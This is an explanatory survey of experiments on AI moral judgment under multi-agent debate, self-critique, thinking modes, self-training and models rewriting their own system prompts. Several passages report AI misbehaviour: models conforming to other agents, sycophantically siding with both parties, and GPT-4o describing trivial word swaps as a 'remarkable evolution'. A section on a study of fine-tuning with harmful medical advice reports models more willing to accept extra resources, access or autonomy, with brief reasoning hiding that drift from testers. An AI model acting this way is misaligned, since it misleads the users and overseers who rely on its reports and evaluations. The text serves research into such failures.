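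The high rating the agents reached is easy to defend, since refusing would condemn both children, but their discussion did little to improve the case for it. The first message, which gave a rating of 2, already mentioned the coercion and the chance to save one child. Later messages added that the choice might show "moral resilience" and lead to personal growth, then repeated these points in nearly the same words. After the first message, neither agent argued for a lower rating.

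The small steps may have mattered. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models arguments for positions at different distances from their own on a seven-point scale. When the position was one or two points away, models moved 30 to 50% of the way toward it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24% of the way. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness and clarity explained little of this. Two agents that each go slightly further than the last speaker might therefore end up at a position that neither would have accepted from a single argument.

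One discussion can't represent the whole experiment, but an automated analysis of the texts also found little sign of better reasoning. The discussions contained fewer markers of reasoning than the solo arguments did, and fewer phrases that people associate with openness to other views. Keshmirian and colleagues call the result "more impoverished discourse". Human raters found that the models' arguments roughly matched the models' ratings (a correlation of 0.58), but this doesn't show that the arguments were strong.

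The prompt for the private reflection included the whole discussion, so each agent could see its earlier ratings and may have kept its final rating consistent with them. The private final ratings are therefore not clear evidence that the agents were sincerely persuaded rather than just being agreeable.

Besides interacting with others, each group member writes six messages before its final reflection and is told to seek consensus, whereas a solo model answers once. A solo model that reconsidered its answer six times might have drifted just as far, as the agents in the Korean sealed monologues did. The wording alone could also matter. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that four OpenAI models all gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem when asked whether an act was morally permissible, although one of them had rarely done so when asked "Should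 I...?"

Agents may agree even without the instruction to seek consensus. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), small Llama models held 362 debates without it and usually ended with similar positions, especially in longer debates. This helps explain why agents agree, but not why they agree on accepting more harm.

### Everyday dilemmas and speaking order

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied discussions between different models, which lean toward different verdicts on the same case. They chose 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The prompt told them that finding the correct verdict mattered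 more than agreeing.

In the simultaneous format, two models answered independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation, and both answered again, for up to four rounds. In the turn-by-turn format, the second model read the first model's answer before giving its own. The table shows the results of the simultaneous debates. Two of the figures for the Claude and Gemini pair are approximate because the published percentages add up to 103%.

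| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | about half | over a third | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, so the final verdicts in its debates resembled its own first verdicts, which blamed only the other party in 79 to 85% of cases. In most of the debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the other model had adopted GPT's verdict. A reader who saw only the outcome might mistake this for two models weighing the case and coming to favor the poster.

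GPT agreed with Claude more often when it answered second. When the two models answered independently, 66% of debates reached agreement in the first round. In turn-by-turn debates, the share was almost 90% when GPT followed Claude but only about 40% when Claude followed GPT. Claude therefore disagreed with GPT more often after reading GPT's answer than when answering independently.

To measure these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates. It estimates how much the odds of a language model giving a verdict rise if it gave the same verdict in the previous round (inertia), and how much they rise for each earlier speaker in the current round who gave that verdict (conformity).

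| Model | Inertia: odds multiplied by | Conformity within a round: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would blame nobody in a particular case 10% of the time. If the previous speaker has blamed nobody, that chance rises to about 51% for GPT and 37% for Gemini, but stays at about 10% for Claude. Adding a term for features shared within a debate lowers the estimates but doesn't change the ranking of the three models. In further debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, however, an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one.

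The contrast in GPT's behavior is good evidence that the format affected the verdict. GPT could read Claude's reasons in both formats, but it usually resisted them if it had already given an answer and often followed them if it hadn't. If the verdict had depended mainly on the quality of the reasons, whether GPT had already answered should have mattered much less. In three-way debates, which nearly always ended in agreement, GPT steered over 70% of cases toward blaming only the other party when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

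The instructions also affected agreement. When the prompt gave consensus and correctness equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often, and the share of GPT–Gemini debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. Under a prompt to focus on convincing the opponent, that share rose to 23.9%. GPT remained the least flexible under the equal-weight prompt, so the models' relative flexibility was more stable than the rate of agreement.

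### Which values accompany a change

To see whether models that agreed on a verdict also agreed on the reasons, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. For example, if each explanation has five values and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

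In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, average similarity rose from 0.27–0.35 in the first round to 0.42–0.45 in the last. In debates that never reached consensus, it rose only from 0.23–0.29 to about 0.3. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often adopted the values of personal liberty that GPT emphasized, such as autonomy and consent. GPT rarely changed its verdict, and when it did so, it most often adopted the value of empathy and understanding.

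Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these inherited values as a rough sign of what the models found convincing. They may be right, but a model that switched for another reason would still have to justify its new verdict, and it could reuse the opponent's explanation to do so. If Claude now blames only the other party, for example, it will naturally mention the poster's boundaries. One could test this by comparing the values Claude cites after switching with those it cites when it reaches the same verdict alone. If they are the same, the new values probably came with the verdict rather than causing the switch.

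The labels are also imprecise. When a human judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the same explanations, their labels had an average similarity of only 0.53. Averages across thousands of messages are therefore more trustworthy than the labels for any single debate.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

Both experiments compare discussion with solo verdicts, but more specific controls would show what produced the difference.

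| Control | What it would reveal | Keshmirian and colleagues | Sachdeva and van Nuenen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers under the discussion prompt, before any exchange | Effect of the prompt alone | Not reported | Yes |
| As many rounds alone as in the group | Effect of reconsidering | No | No |
| Other agents' verdicts without their reasons | Effect of knowing what others think | No | No |
| Good and bad reasons for the same verdict | Sensitivity to the quality of reasons | No | No |
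| Different speaking orders | Effect of the format | No | Yes |

The first control mattered a great deal for Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model alone on all 1,000 cases three times, without mentioning a debate in the prompt. Gemini blamed both parties in about 25% of cases and only the other party in about 27%. In the first round of the simultaneous debates, before it had read anything from another model, the figures were about 7% and 51%. The three solo runs were almost identical overall, so sampling variation can't explain the gap. GPT and Claude changed much less. Anyone who compared only Gemini's solo verdicts with its verdicts after a debate would have attributed this change to the discussion, when the prompt had caused it before the discussion began.

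Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used two controls on difficult factual questions. When GPT-4o agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. When they saw the other agents' answers without reasons, they switched 29% of the remaining answers to another agent's. Adding the reasons persuaded some agents who had not yet switched, but 34% of those switches were from right to wrong and only 30% from wrong to right. The majority vote was correct 77.35% of the time both after full discussion and after solitary reconsideration.

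Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers can't count corrections in the same way. But they could give agents arguments that misstate the facts of a case, such as a claim that the doctor would spare both children if the parent refused. If an agent found these arguments as persuasive as accurate ones, it would not be responding to good reasons. Hao and colleagues' results are somewhat concerning. In cases they selected because agents seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it came without an explanation and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false explanation.

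Researchers should also vary the number of agents on each side. Wang and Koch placed a model among three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions on moral dilemmas. The more capable models resisted a majority but yielded when all three copies opposed them. This looks like conformity, but when the last ally switches sides, there is also one fewer argument for the model's position and one more against it. Repeating the same arguments under different numbers of names would separate the effect of conformity from the effect of the arguments. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) recommends a broader check on whether evidence and legitimate disagreement survive the discussion.

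Even a unanimous verdict may hide disagreement. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete factual statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is...", then had other agents all insist on a wrong answer, such as Rome. They examined each model's internal activity as it answered. In three of four models, agents that gave in still represented the unstated fact behind their original answer, here Spain. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief.

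They also found that hiding an agent's earlier answer made one small model give in 89% of the time, up from 8%. This resembles GPT's behavior in the moral debates and suggests that GPT's stubbornness may come largely from seeing its own previous verdict. Silent dissent would be harder to look for in moral debates, because the method searches for a definite unstated fact, and it isn't obvious what that fact would be for a moral verdict.

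## Experiments in which a model criticizes or rethinks its own judgments

A model can also reconsider a moral answer without other agents. Researchers tell it to criticize and rewrite its answer, give it time to think before it answers, or train it on its own ratings of moral arguments. These methods often make the answers safer or more consistent, but the improvement may come from the instructions or earlier training rather than from better judgment.

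### The critique-and-revise loop

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app that will do it. The researchers then prompt the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises the user not to do it.

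The researchers then replaced the original answer with the new one and ran the loop again. The model revised its answer to each request four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, many of them similar. The researchers then trained another model on the revised answers, so that it would give similar answers without going through the loop. In a second stage of training, a model chose the less harmful answer from each pair, and these choices replaced human ratings of harm.

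The loop changes only the answers and not the principles, and Brophy objected to it for that reason. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and that a wider group of people should develop them in future. Other experiments let a model rewrite its own instructions.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions seem to have made the answers slightly more harmless but also less helpful, judging by scores from a separate model trained on human ratings.

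The critiques seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Bai and colleagues found that many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. When they asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse but large models did about as well. The instruction to remove harmful content, rather than the critique, probably guided the revisions.

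A more recent method, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar loop without any training. The model receives the whole list of principles along with the user's question. It answers, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model criticizes and revises the answer. Otherwise the first answer stands. The method accepts any list of principles, and Bell and colleagues take no position on which ones are correct.

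They report that Reflect substantially reduced serious violations of the principles, even when the principles were quite different from those the models' developers had emphasized. But it was generally ineffective at undoing a model's safety training. The end point therefore depends on what the model learned in training as well as the principles in the prompt.

### What levelling off means

If a model keeps revising, its answers may eventually stop improving. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using general instructions such as a request to make sure the answer is unbiased and doesn't rely on stereotypes. Such instructions don't identify particular faults, so the model has to find them itself.

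They used six tasks, not all of them about morality. The models went through ten rounds when removing toxic language from text and when writing sentences that had to include certain words. The models went through five rounds when answering questions that invite social stereotypes, detecting attempts to obtain harmful content, answering questions about images, and finding objects in images.

On every task, the model did better with the instructions than without them, and its performance then levelled off. This usually took one round for multiple-choice questions and longer for free text. Liu and colleagues call this convergence, but it means only that average scores stopped changing.

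They propose that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write. Its answers then vary less, so performance settles. To measure the concept, they trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic text and compared the pattern it relied on with the internal activity of Zephyr, a small open model. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of the model's answers varied.

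As the rounds went on, the internal activity became less like the toxic pattern and uncertainty fell. A second classifier could predict with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty had risen or fallen between two rounds from the change in the concept. The two are therefore related, but repeating the instruction might have caused both changes.

Runs with immoral instructions also settled, but at a more toxic level than with no instructions. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral run, the model's internal activity immediately became more toxic. Some of this jump may simply reflect the immoral text in the model's input. Still, the earlier moral rounds did little to prevent the jump.

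Levelling off is weak evidence of good judgment. Suppose a text has a toxicity score of 40, and each revision moves the score halfway to whatever target the instruction sets.

| Round | Instruction asks for a score of 8 | Instruction asks for a score of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 24 | 56 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 68 |
| 4 | 10 | 70 |
| 5 | 9 | 71 |

Both columns flatten at the same rate. The flattening shows that the model has nearly finished following its instructions, whether or not the instructions were good.

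Liu and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a better answer and put that standard in the prompt, so the model's improvement looks more like the effect of a repeated instruction than like better judgment. A more informative test would ask the model only to reconsider its answer, without naming a goal, and check whether the answer still moved in the same direction.

### Instant and thinking modes

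Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can therefore compare a model's quick judgments with its more considered ones without telling it what to aim for. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made this comparison with five recent models. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times with thinking on and three times with it off, for 3,000 calls in total. The scenarios included trolley problems, questions about loyalty and authority, and current controversies such as editing the genes of embryos. For each scenario, the model reported whether the act was permissible and which of six ethical frameworks it had used.

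Ten scenarios had two wordings each. Another ten had three versions that differed in a demographic detail, such as a person's nationality or income. In the table, arrows point from the instant-mode result to the thinking-mode result.

| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Same verdict for both wordings (of 10) | Verdicts differed by demographic detail (of 10) |
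|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

Thinking rarely changed a verdict, and some of the changes are probably sampling variation. Even within one mode, a model's three verdicts on the same prompt differed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Madur compared majority verdicts, which removes some but not all of this noise. The framework labels changed more often, but there were more ways for them to change, with six possible labels and only two possible verdicts.

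Madur reports the direction of change only for the labels models gave their own answers. DeepSeek called its answers utilitarian 43% of the time in instant mode and 48% in thinking mode. GPT-5.5 went from 30% to 34%, but it also chose the deontological label (duties and rights) slightly more often. The other three models' labels hardly changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that thinking favors a particular moral theory.

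Consistency across wordings did not rise, but it was already so high that it had little room to. Verdicts varied less with demographic details in three of the five models. This is encouraging, but each change involves only one or two sets of scenarios, and less variation isn't always better. In one set, DeepSeek's instant verdicts allowed an unemployed parent with hungry children and a working-class parent whose paycheck was late to steal food, but not a middle-class professional who just didn't pay. Madur counts this as inconsistency, but most people would give the same verdicts, since the professional didn't need to steal.

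Madur also found that thinking made the models agree more often on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. The five models form ten pairs, of which an average of 5.4 agreed in instant mode and 6.7 in thinking mode. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.026), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Another problem is that Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them. If some of the disagreement was due to chance, a second run in instant mode would probably also have shown more agreement. Chance can also reduce agreement, and on four of the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, one model dissented after thinking. Over the whole set, the share of model pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to about 91%. Running instant mode twice would show how much of this small rise came from thinking.

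The models also did very different amounts of thinking. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, and Gemini's instant mode already included a little reasoning because its developer doesn't let users switch it off completely. The study therefore fairly tests whether turning on the setting matters, but for some models it hardly tests reflection.

### Revising toward the typical answer

A comparison with people gives one reason to doubt that models benefit from rethinking. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five models to answer questions, then showed them an earlier answer and let them change it. None of the tasks involved moral judgment. In the first, participants read a film review and guessed the reviewer's score out of ten. In the second, they chose the reasoning that best explained an answer to a mathematics question, and in the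 third, they worked out the order of events in a story.

Revision improved people's judgments on all three tasks but made little difference to the models on two of them. On the third, film reviews, people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's error rose, by between 5% and 29%. People had more room to improve there because they started with larger errors than the models, but the three best people started at 1.60, about level with the best model, and still reduced their error to 1.21.

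For the mathematics questions, the researchers also had each model answer again several times without seeing its first answer. They turned the explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and took the average as the model's typical answer. All five models' revised explanations were closer to this average than their first explanations had been. People's revisions moved slightly away from their average. Tao and colleagues conclude that models mostly generate a fresh answer influenced by the old one, whereas people look for particular mistakes.

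The researchers explain this by saying that rereading an answer gives a model no new information about what is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who reread their own answers received no new information either. A second test suggests that the models also had trouble finding better answers. When told that their answer to a mathematics question was wrong, the five models chose the right one between 17% and 41% of the time. Guessing among the remaining three options would have given 33%, and only two models did clearly better.

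The prompt's wording was partly responsible. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked whether the model agreed. When a neutral prompt told models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, they revised the film ratings much less often, and revising did less harm, though still some. The models were also fairly old, but two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, got slightly worse at the mathematics task when they revised.

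We don't know whether models do the same with moral questions. Suppose a researcher starts a model from ten different views on assisted dying and asks it to reconsider each one. If every revision drifts toward the model's typical answer, the ten views will converge even if the model never produces a good reason to change any of them. E would then depend on F and very little on V, as it did in the Korean discussions about energy and housing. Researchers could check for this by first measuring the model's typical answer, as Tao and colleagues did. Measuring that answer, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require knowing which moral answer is right.

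### Brief reasoning can hide a change in values

Thinking can also make a model's values appear more stable than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) deliberately changed a model's values and then tested it with different amounts of reasoning. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions. For one version all the answers were correct, and for the others some or all were subtly harmful. Earlier research had shown that training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in others.

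The main test used 30 non-medical questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would accept more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. Only a clear refusal counted as a good answer. Kaplan let the models reason up to a fixed number of tokens, then had them answer even if they had not finished reasoning. The table shows the percentage of good answers.

| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | Trained on correct advice | 75% harmful advice | 100% harmful advice |
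|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 63.5 | 44.6 |
| 256 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 73.5 |
| 1,024 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 79.1 |
| 4,096 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Without reasoning, the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave 20.9 percentage points fewer good answers than the one trained on correct advice. With 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a long paragraph, the gap fell to 4.7 points. In most of these cases, the model was cut off before it finished reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably narrow the gap further.

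Kaplan had another model rate the reasoning to check whether the model was reaching selfish conclusions and then hiding them. Selfish reasoning was followed by a good answer in under 2% of cases. A different test suggests that the content of the reasoning was only partly responsible for the drop in the gap. When he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, or with one empty sentence repeated many times, the gap fell from 23 points to about 15, compared with about 5 when the model used its own reasoning. The effect of the filler is uncertain, because only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

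Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. The third explanation is that reasoning improved the answers of every version, which leaves less room for differences near the top of the scale, though this effect is too small to explain the whole change.

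Kaplan also measured power-seeking in the model's internal activity. By this measure, the version trained on advice that was 75% harmful was 71% of the way from the version trained on correct advice to the one trained only on harmful advice. He takes this as evidence that the change was still there when reasoning hid it. But he took these measurements with reasoning switched off, so they don't show what was happening inside the model while it reasoned.

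An optimist could call this a success for reflection, because the model had picked up bad values from bad examples and brief reflection led it back to better ones. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that Fred's extrapolated volition would leave out his hatred. This reading is reasonable if the second explanation is right, but much less convincing if a row of dots can produce part of the same effect.

The table also shows the limits of this kind of reflection. With 100% harmful advice, a gap of about 17 points remained after 4,096 tokens, so a large enough change in V still affected the end point. Many companies shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, which would expose their users to the values that reasoning had concealed. Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without reasoning. The study covered only two small models, one of which can't reason before answering, so it is unclear how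 well the result applies to larger ones.

### Training a model on its own ratings of moral arguments

The experiments described so far either leave the model as it is or train it toward principles that people chose. A more ambitious idea is to let a model improve its moral reasoning by judging its own arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026) tested this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4, hoping that a model that learned to argue better would also learn to judge better.

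They first had a larger Gemma model extract moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. One typical conflict is whether a man may steal bread to feed a starving child. A logic program kept only the dilemmas in which each of the two duties could be fulfilled alone but not both together. This ruled out easy compromises and left 156 dilemmas. The model had to resolve each one from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics.

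For every dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight answers and then compared them in pairs, judging which was better argued. There are 28 possible pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. The software then gave each answer a strength, s, chosen to fit the results of the comparisons according to the formula

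P(answer i beats answer j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + ν e^sⱼ)

where ν is a number greater than 1 that allows for ties. With ν = 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. After a penalty for length, training made the model more likely to write answers that scored above the average of the other seven, and less likely to write those that scored below it. The judge was the same model as the writer, so it changed as training went on. This comes close to the circularity that worried Carlsmith, since the model that emerges from the process also decides whether the process is going well.

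The researchers then tested the model on new material. One test used ambiguous moral choices and reversed the order of the options. Another used 1,391 requests for personal advice, each told from two opposing sides. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it sided with the narrator both times, for example by telling each of two quarreling roommates that the other was to blame. In a third test, the model had to give the moral of a fable.

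| Measure | Scored by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | No judge needed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | The model itself | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Advice is indirect | Larger Gemma model | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | No judge needed | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | The model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
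| Accepts the user's framing | Larger Gemma model | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | No judge needed | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less than half as often. But it was about as sycophantic as before, more likely to accept the way a user described a problem, and slightly worse at fables.

The two judges disagree widely about how often the model accepted the user's framing. The larger model flagged nearly all the answers that the smaller one flagged and many more, so it seems to have used a much stricter standard. With the smaller judge, the untrained and trained models each scored their own answers, so the rise from 5.2% to 7.5% could have come from a change in the judge. The larger judge stayed the same throughout, and the share of answers it flagged still rose by 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5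 to 7.0). The trained model therefore probably accepted users' framing more often, but we can't tell how often, because the judges disagree and nobody compared either one's ratings of framing with human ratings.

The training seems to have taught the model a writing style that the judge tended to reward. Whichever ethical perspective it was arguing from, the model used words such as "must" and "should" far more, and "because" and "though" less. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts will take its premises from the easiest source, usually the user's own description. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why the model became both firmer and easier to steer. The same combination appeared in two further training runs, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's reasoning.

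Training reduced an order effect and probably increased the model's dependence on framing. A researcher who tested invariance only by reversing the options would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved. The reduction in the order effect also did not carry over to other tasks. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

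The researchers also tried putting four examples in the untrained model's prompt instead of training it. With examples chosen to discourage sycophancy and order effects, its verdict changed with the order of the options 2.1% of the time and it sided with both narrators 26.8% of the time, both better than the trained model's results. But by its own scoring, the untrained model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases with these examples and 81.4% with randomly chosen ones.

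## Experiments in which a model rewrites its own statement of values

In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers to fit principles that people chose. Some researchers now let models revise the principles too, usually by editing a system prompt or another file of standing instructions. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, uses one such file, called SOUL.md, to set each agent's personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did not let OpenClaw agents edit this file, because an earlier report had described personality drift.

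### Starting from an empty prompt

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to write their own system prompts. Each run started with an empty prompt and repeated these steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note from the version before it.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It tests the draft by talking to a copy of itself that uses the draft.
4. It writes an evaluation. It then adopts the draft, discards it and tries again, or declares that no further change would help, which ends the run.

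The prompt was empty, but the models were not blank. Their developers had already trained them as assistants and may have added hidden instructions.

Stroganov compared three instructions. In the "freedom" instruction, he set no goal and told the model, "What you do with these tools is entirely up to you." In the "happiness" instruction, he asked the model to make itself happier, and in the "improvement" instruction, he asked it to make itself better, by whatever standard it chose. In all three, he said that stopping was acceptable. He ran each model three times with each instruction, for 54 runs in total. He stopped runs after 20 versions of the prompt, except for one GPT-4o run that he extended to 101.

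He says a run has converged when the model ends it. This report describes such a run only as stopped, and the table shows how many runs stopped this way.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
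| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model and only secondarily on the instruction. This is clearly true of the Claude models, which always stopped, usually within three versions. Their results mask how much the instruction mattered for the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs under the freedom instruction, 3 of 12 under happiness and 1 of 12 under improvement. These rates are uncertain because there were only three runs per model and instruction. A technical limit also ended Grok's improvement runs at version 18 or 19, so Grok might have stopped later if they had continued.

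The Claude models tested their drafts more and discarded them more often. Opus held about 14 test conversations per version and discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o held fewer than three and discarded 4%. These differences don't fully explain which models finished, since Gemini discarded 44% of its drafts and still rarely finished.

### Stopping in different places

Among runs that count as having stopped, the same model with the same instruction could end with very different prompts. Under the happiness instruction, one Sonnet run ended with an eight-word prompt, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", and another with a prompt of about 200 words. Two of Grok's three happiness runs kept the name Grok. In the third, the model renamed itself Lumen in its first revision and finished as "an AI of serene joy and resilient harmony".

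In one of Gemini's happiness runs, the model kept returning to earlier personas. In most versions it gave itself a new persona and explained what had been wrong with the last one. As the Gardener, for example, it complained that the tapestry made by its previous persona, the Weaver, was dead because it could not grow. The Gardener or a similar persona appeared four times in 20 versions, and the Weaver three times. The run never reached a point where reflection stopped. It ended on the Gardener because of the cutoff, and would have ended on the Weaver if the cutoff had come one version earlier.

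The prompts did have some values in common. Stroganov used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study, to list the values in the first and last prompts of every run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. The Claude models and GPT-5.1 often mentioned acknowledging uncertainty, but the others almost never did. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value, even when it was free to choose any goal.

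This resembles the partial agreement that Yudkowsky and Carlsmith were willing to settle for. However, models can easily agree on the word "honesty" without agreeing on what it requires. Stroganov counted GPT-4o as valuing honesty when it wrote about accuracy and transparency. Two models that both value honesty might still disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient the odds. Values cards avoid this problem by listing what a person pays attention to.

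A more detailed comparison used 14 groups of keywords, such as words for care or growth. Stroganov measured the overlap between two final prompts as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did for explanations, with 1 meaning that both prompts contained the same groups. The overlap averaged 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for two by different models, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). If every prompt contained eight of the groups, two prompts by the same model would share about six, and two by different models would share about five.

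Models that stopped more often did not have more overlap between their runs. GPT-5.1 had the highest overlap, 0.77, although it stopped in fewer than half of its runs. Sonnet had the lowest, 0.28, although it stopped in all nine. Its shortest prompts had room for very few keywords, which probably explains part of the low overlap.

The averages are also a limited measure of convergence because they include the last prompts of 23 runs that never stopped. And because they combine runs with different instructions, we can't tell from them how much of the difference between a model's runs came from sampling variation and how much came from the instruction.

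### Were the values there already?

Stroganov also asked the models three neutral questions about their values, twice each, without putting them through the loop. One question was what principles guided their responses to people. Gemini was no longer available, but each of the other five models' final prompts overlapped more with that model's own answers to these questions than with the other models' answers. The difference ranged from 0.03 for Grok to 0.17 for GPT-4o. There was little room for a large difference, because the answers typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 groups.

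He concludes that the loop brings out values the model already has. The three shared values support this, since they were present in the first prompts the models adopted. In the notation used earlier, E seems to depend heavily on F. However, the loop may reveal only how the model habitually describes itself. If a model describes itself in much the same way before and after 20 revisions, the revisions probably contributed little.

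The values were not completely stable either. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model included words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty but later dropped those for at least one of them. Some of these changes may have been only in wording. For example, Sonnet dropped every mention of helpfulness when it cut its prompt to eight words, but it may have been relying on its training to make it helpful.

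### Did the revisions improve anything?

GPT-4o wrote 101 versions of its prompt without obvious progress. The prompt stayed at around 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and called the result a "remarkable evolution" in its notes.

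To test whether such changes were improvements, Stroganov sampled revisions from the improvement runs. For each one, he took a question that the model had used to test its draft and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using its old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same in both.

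| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
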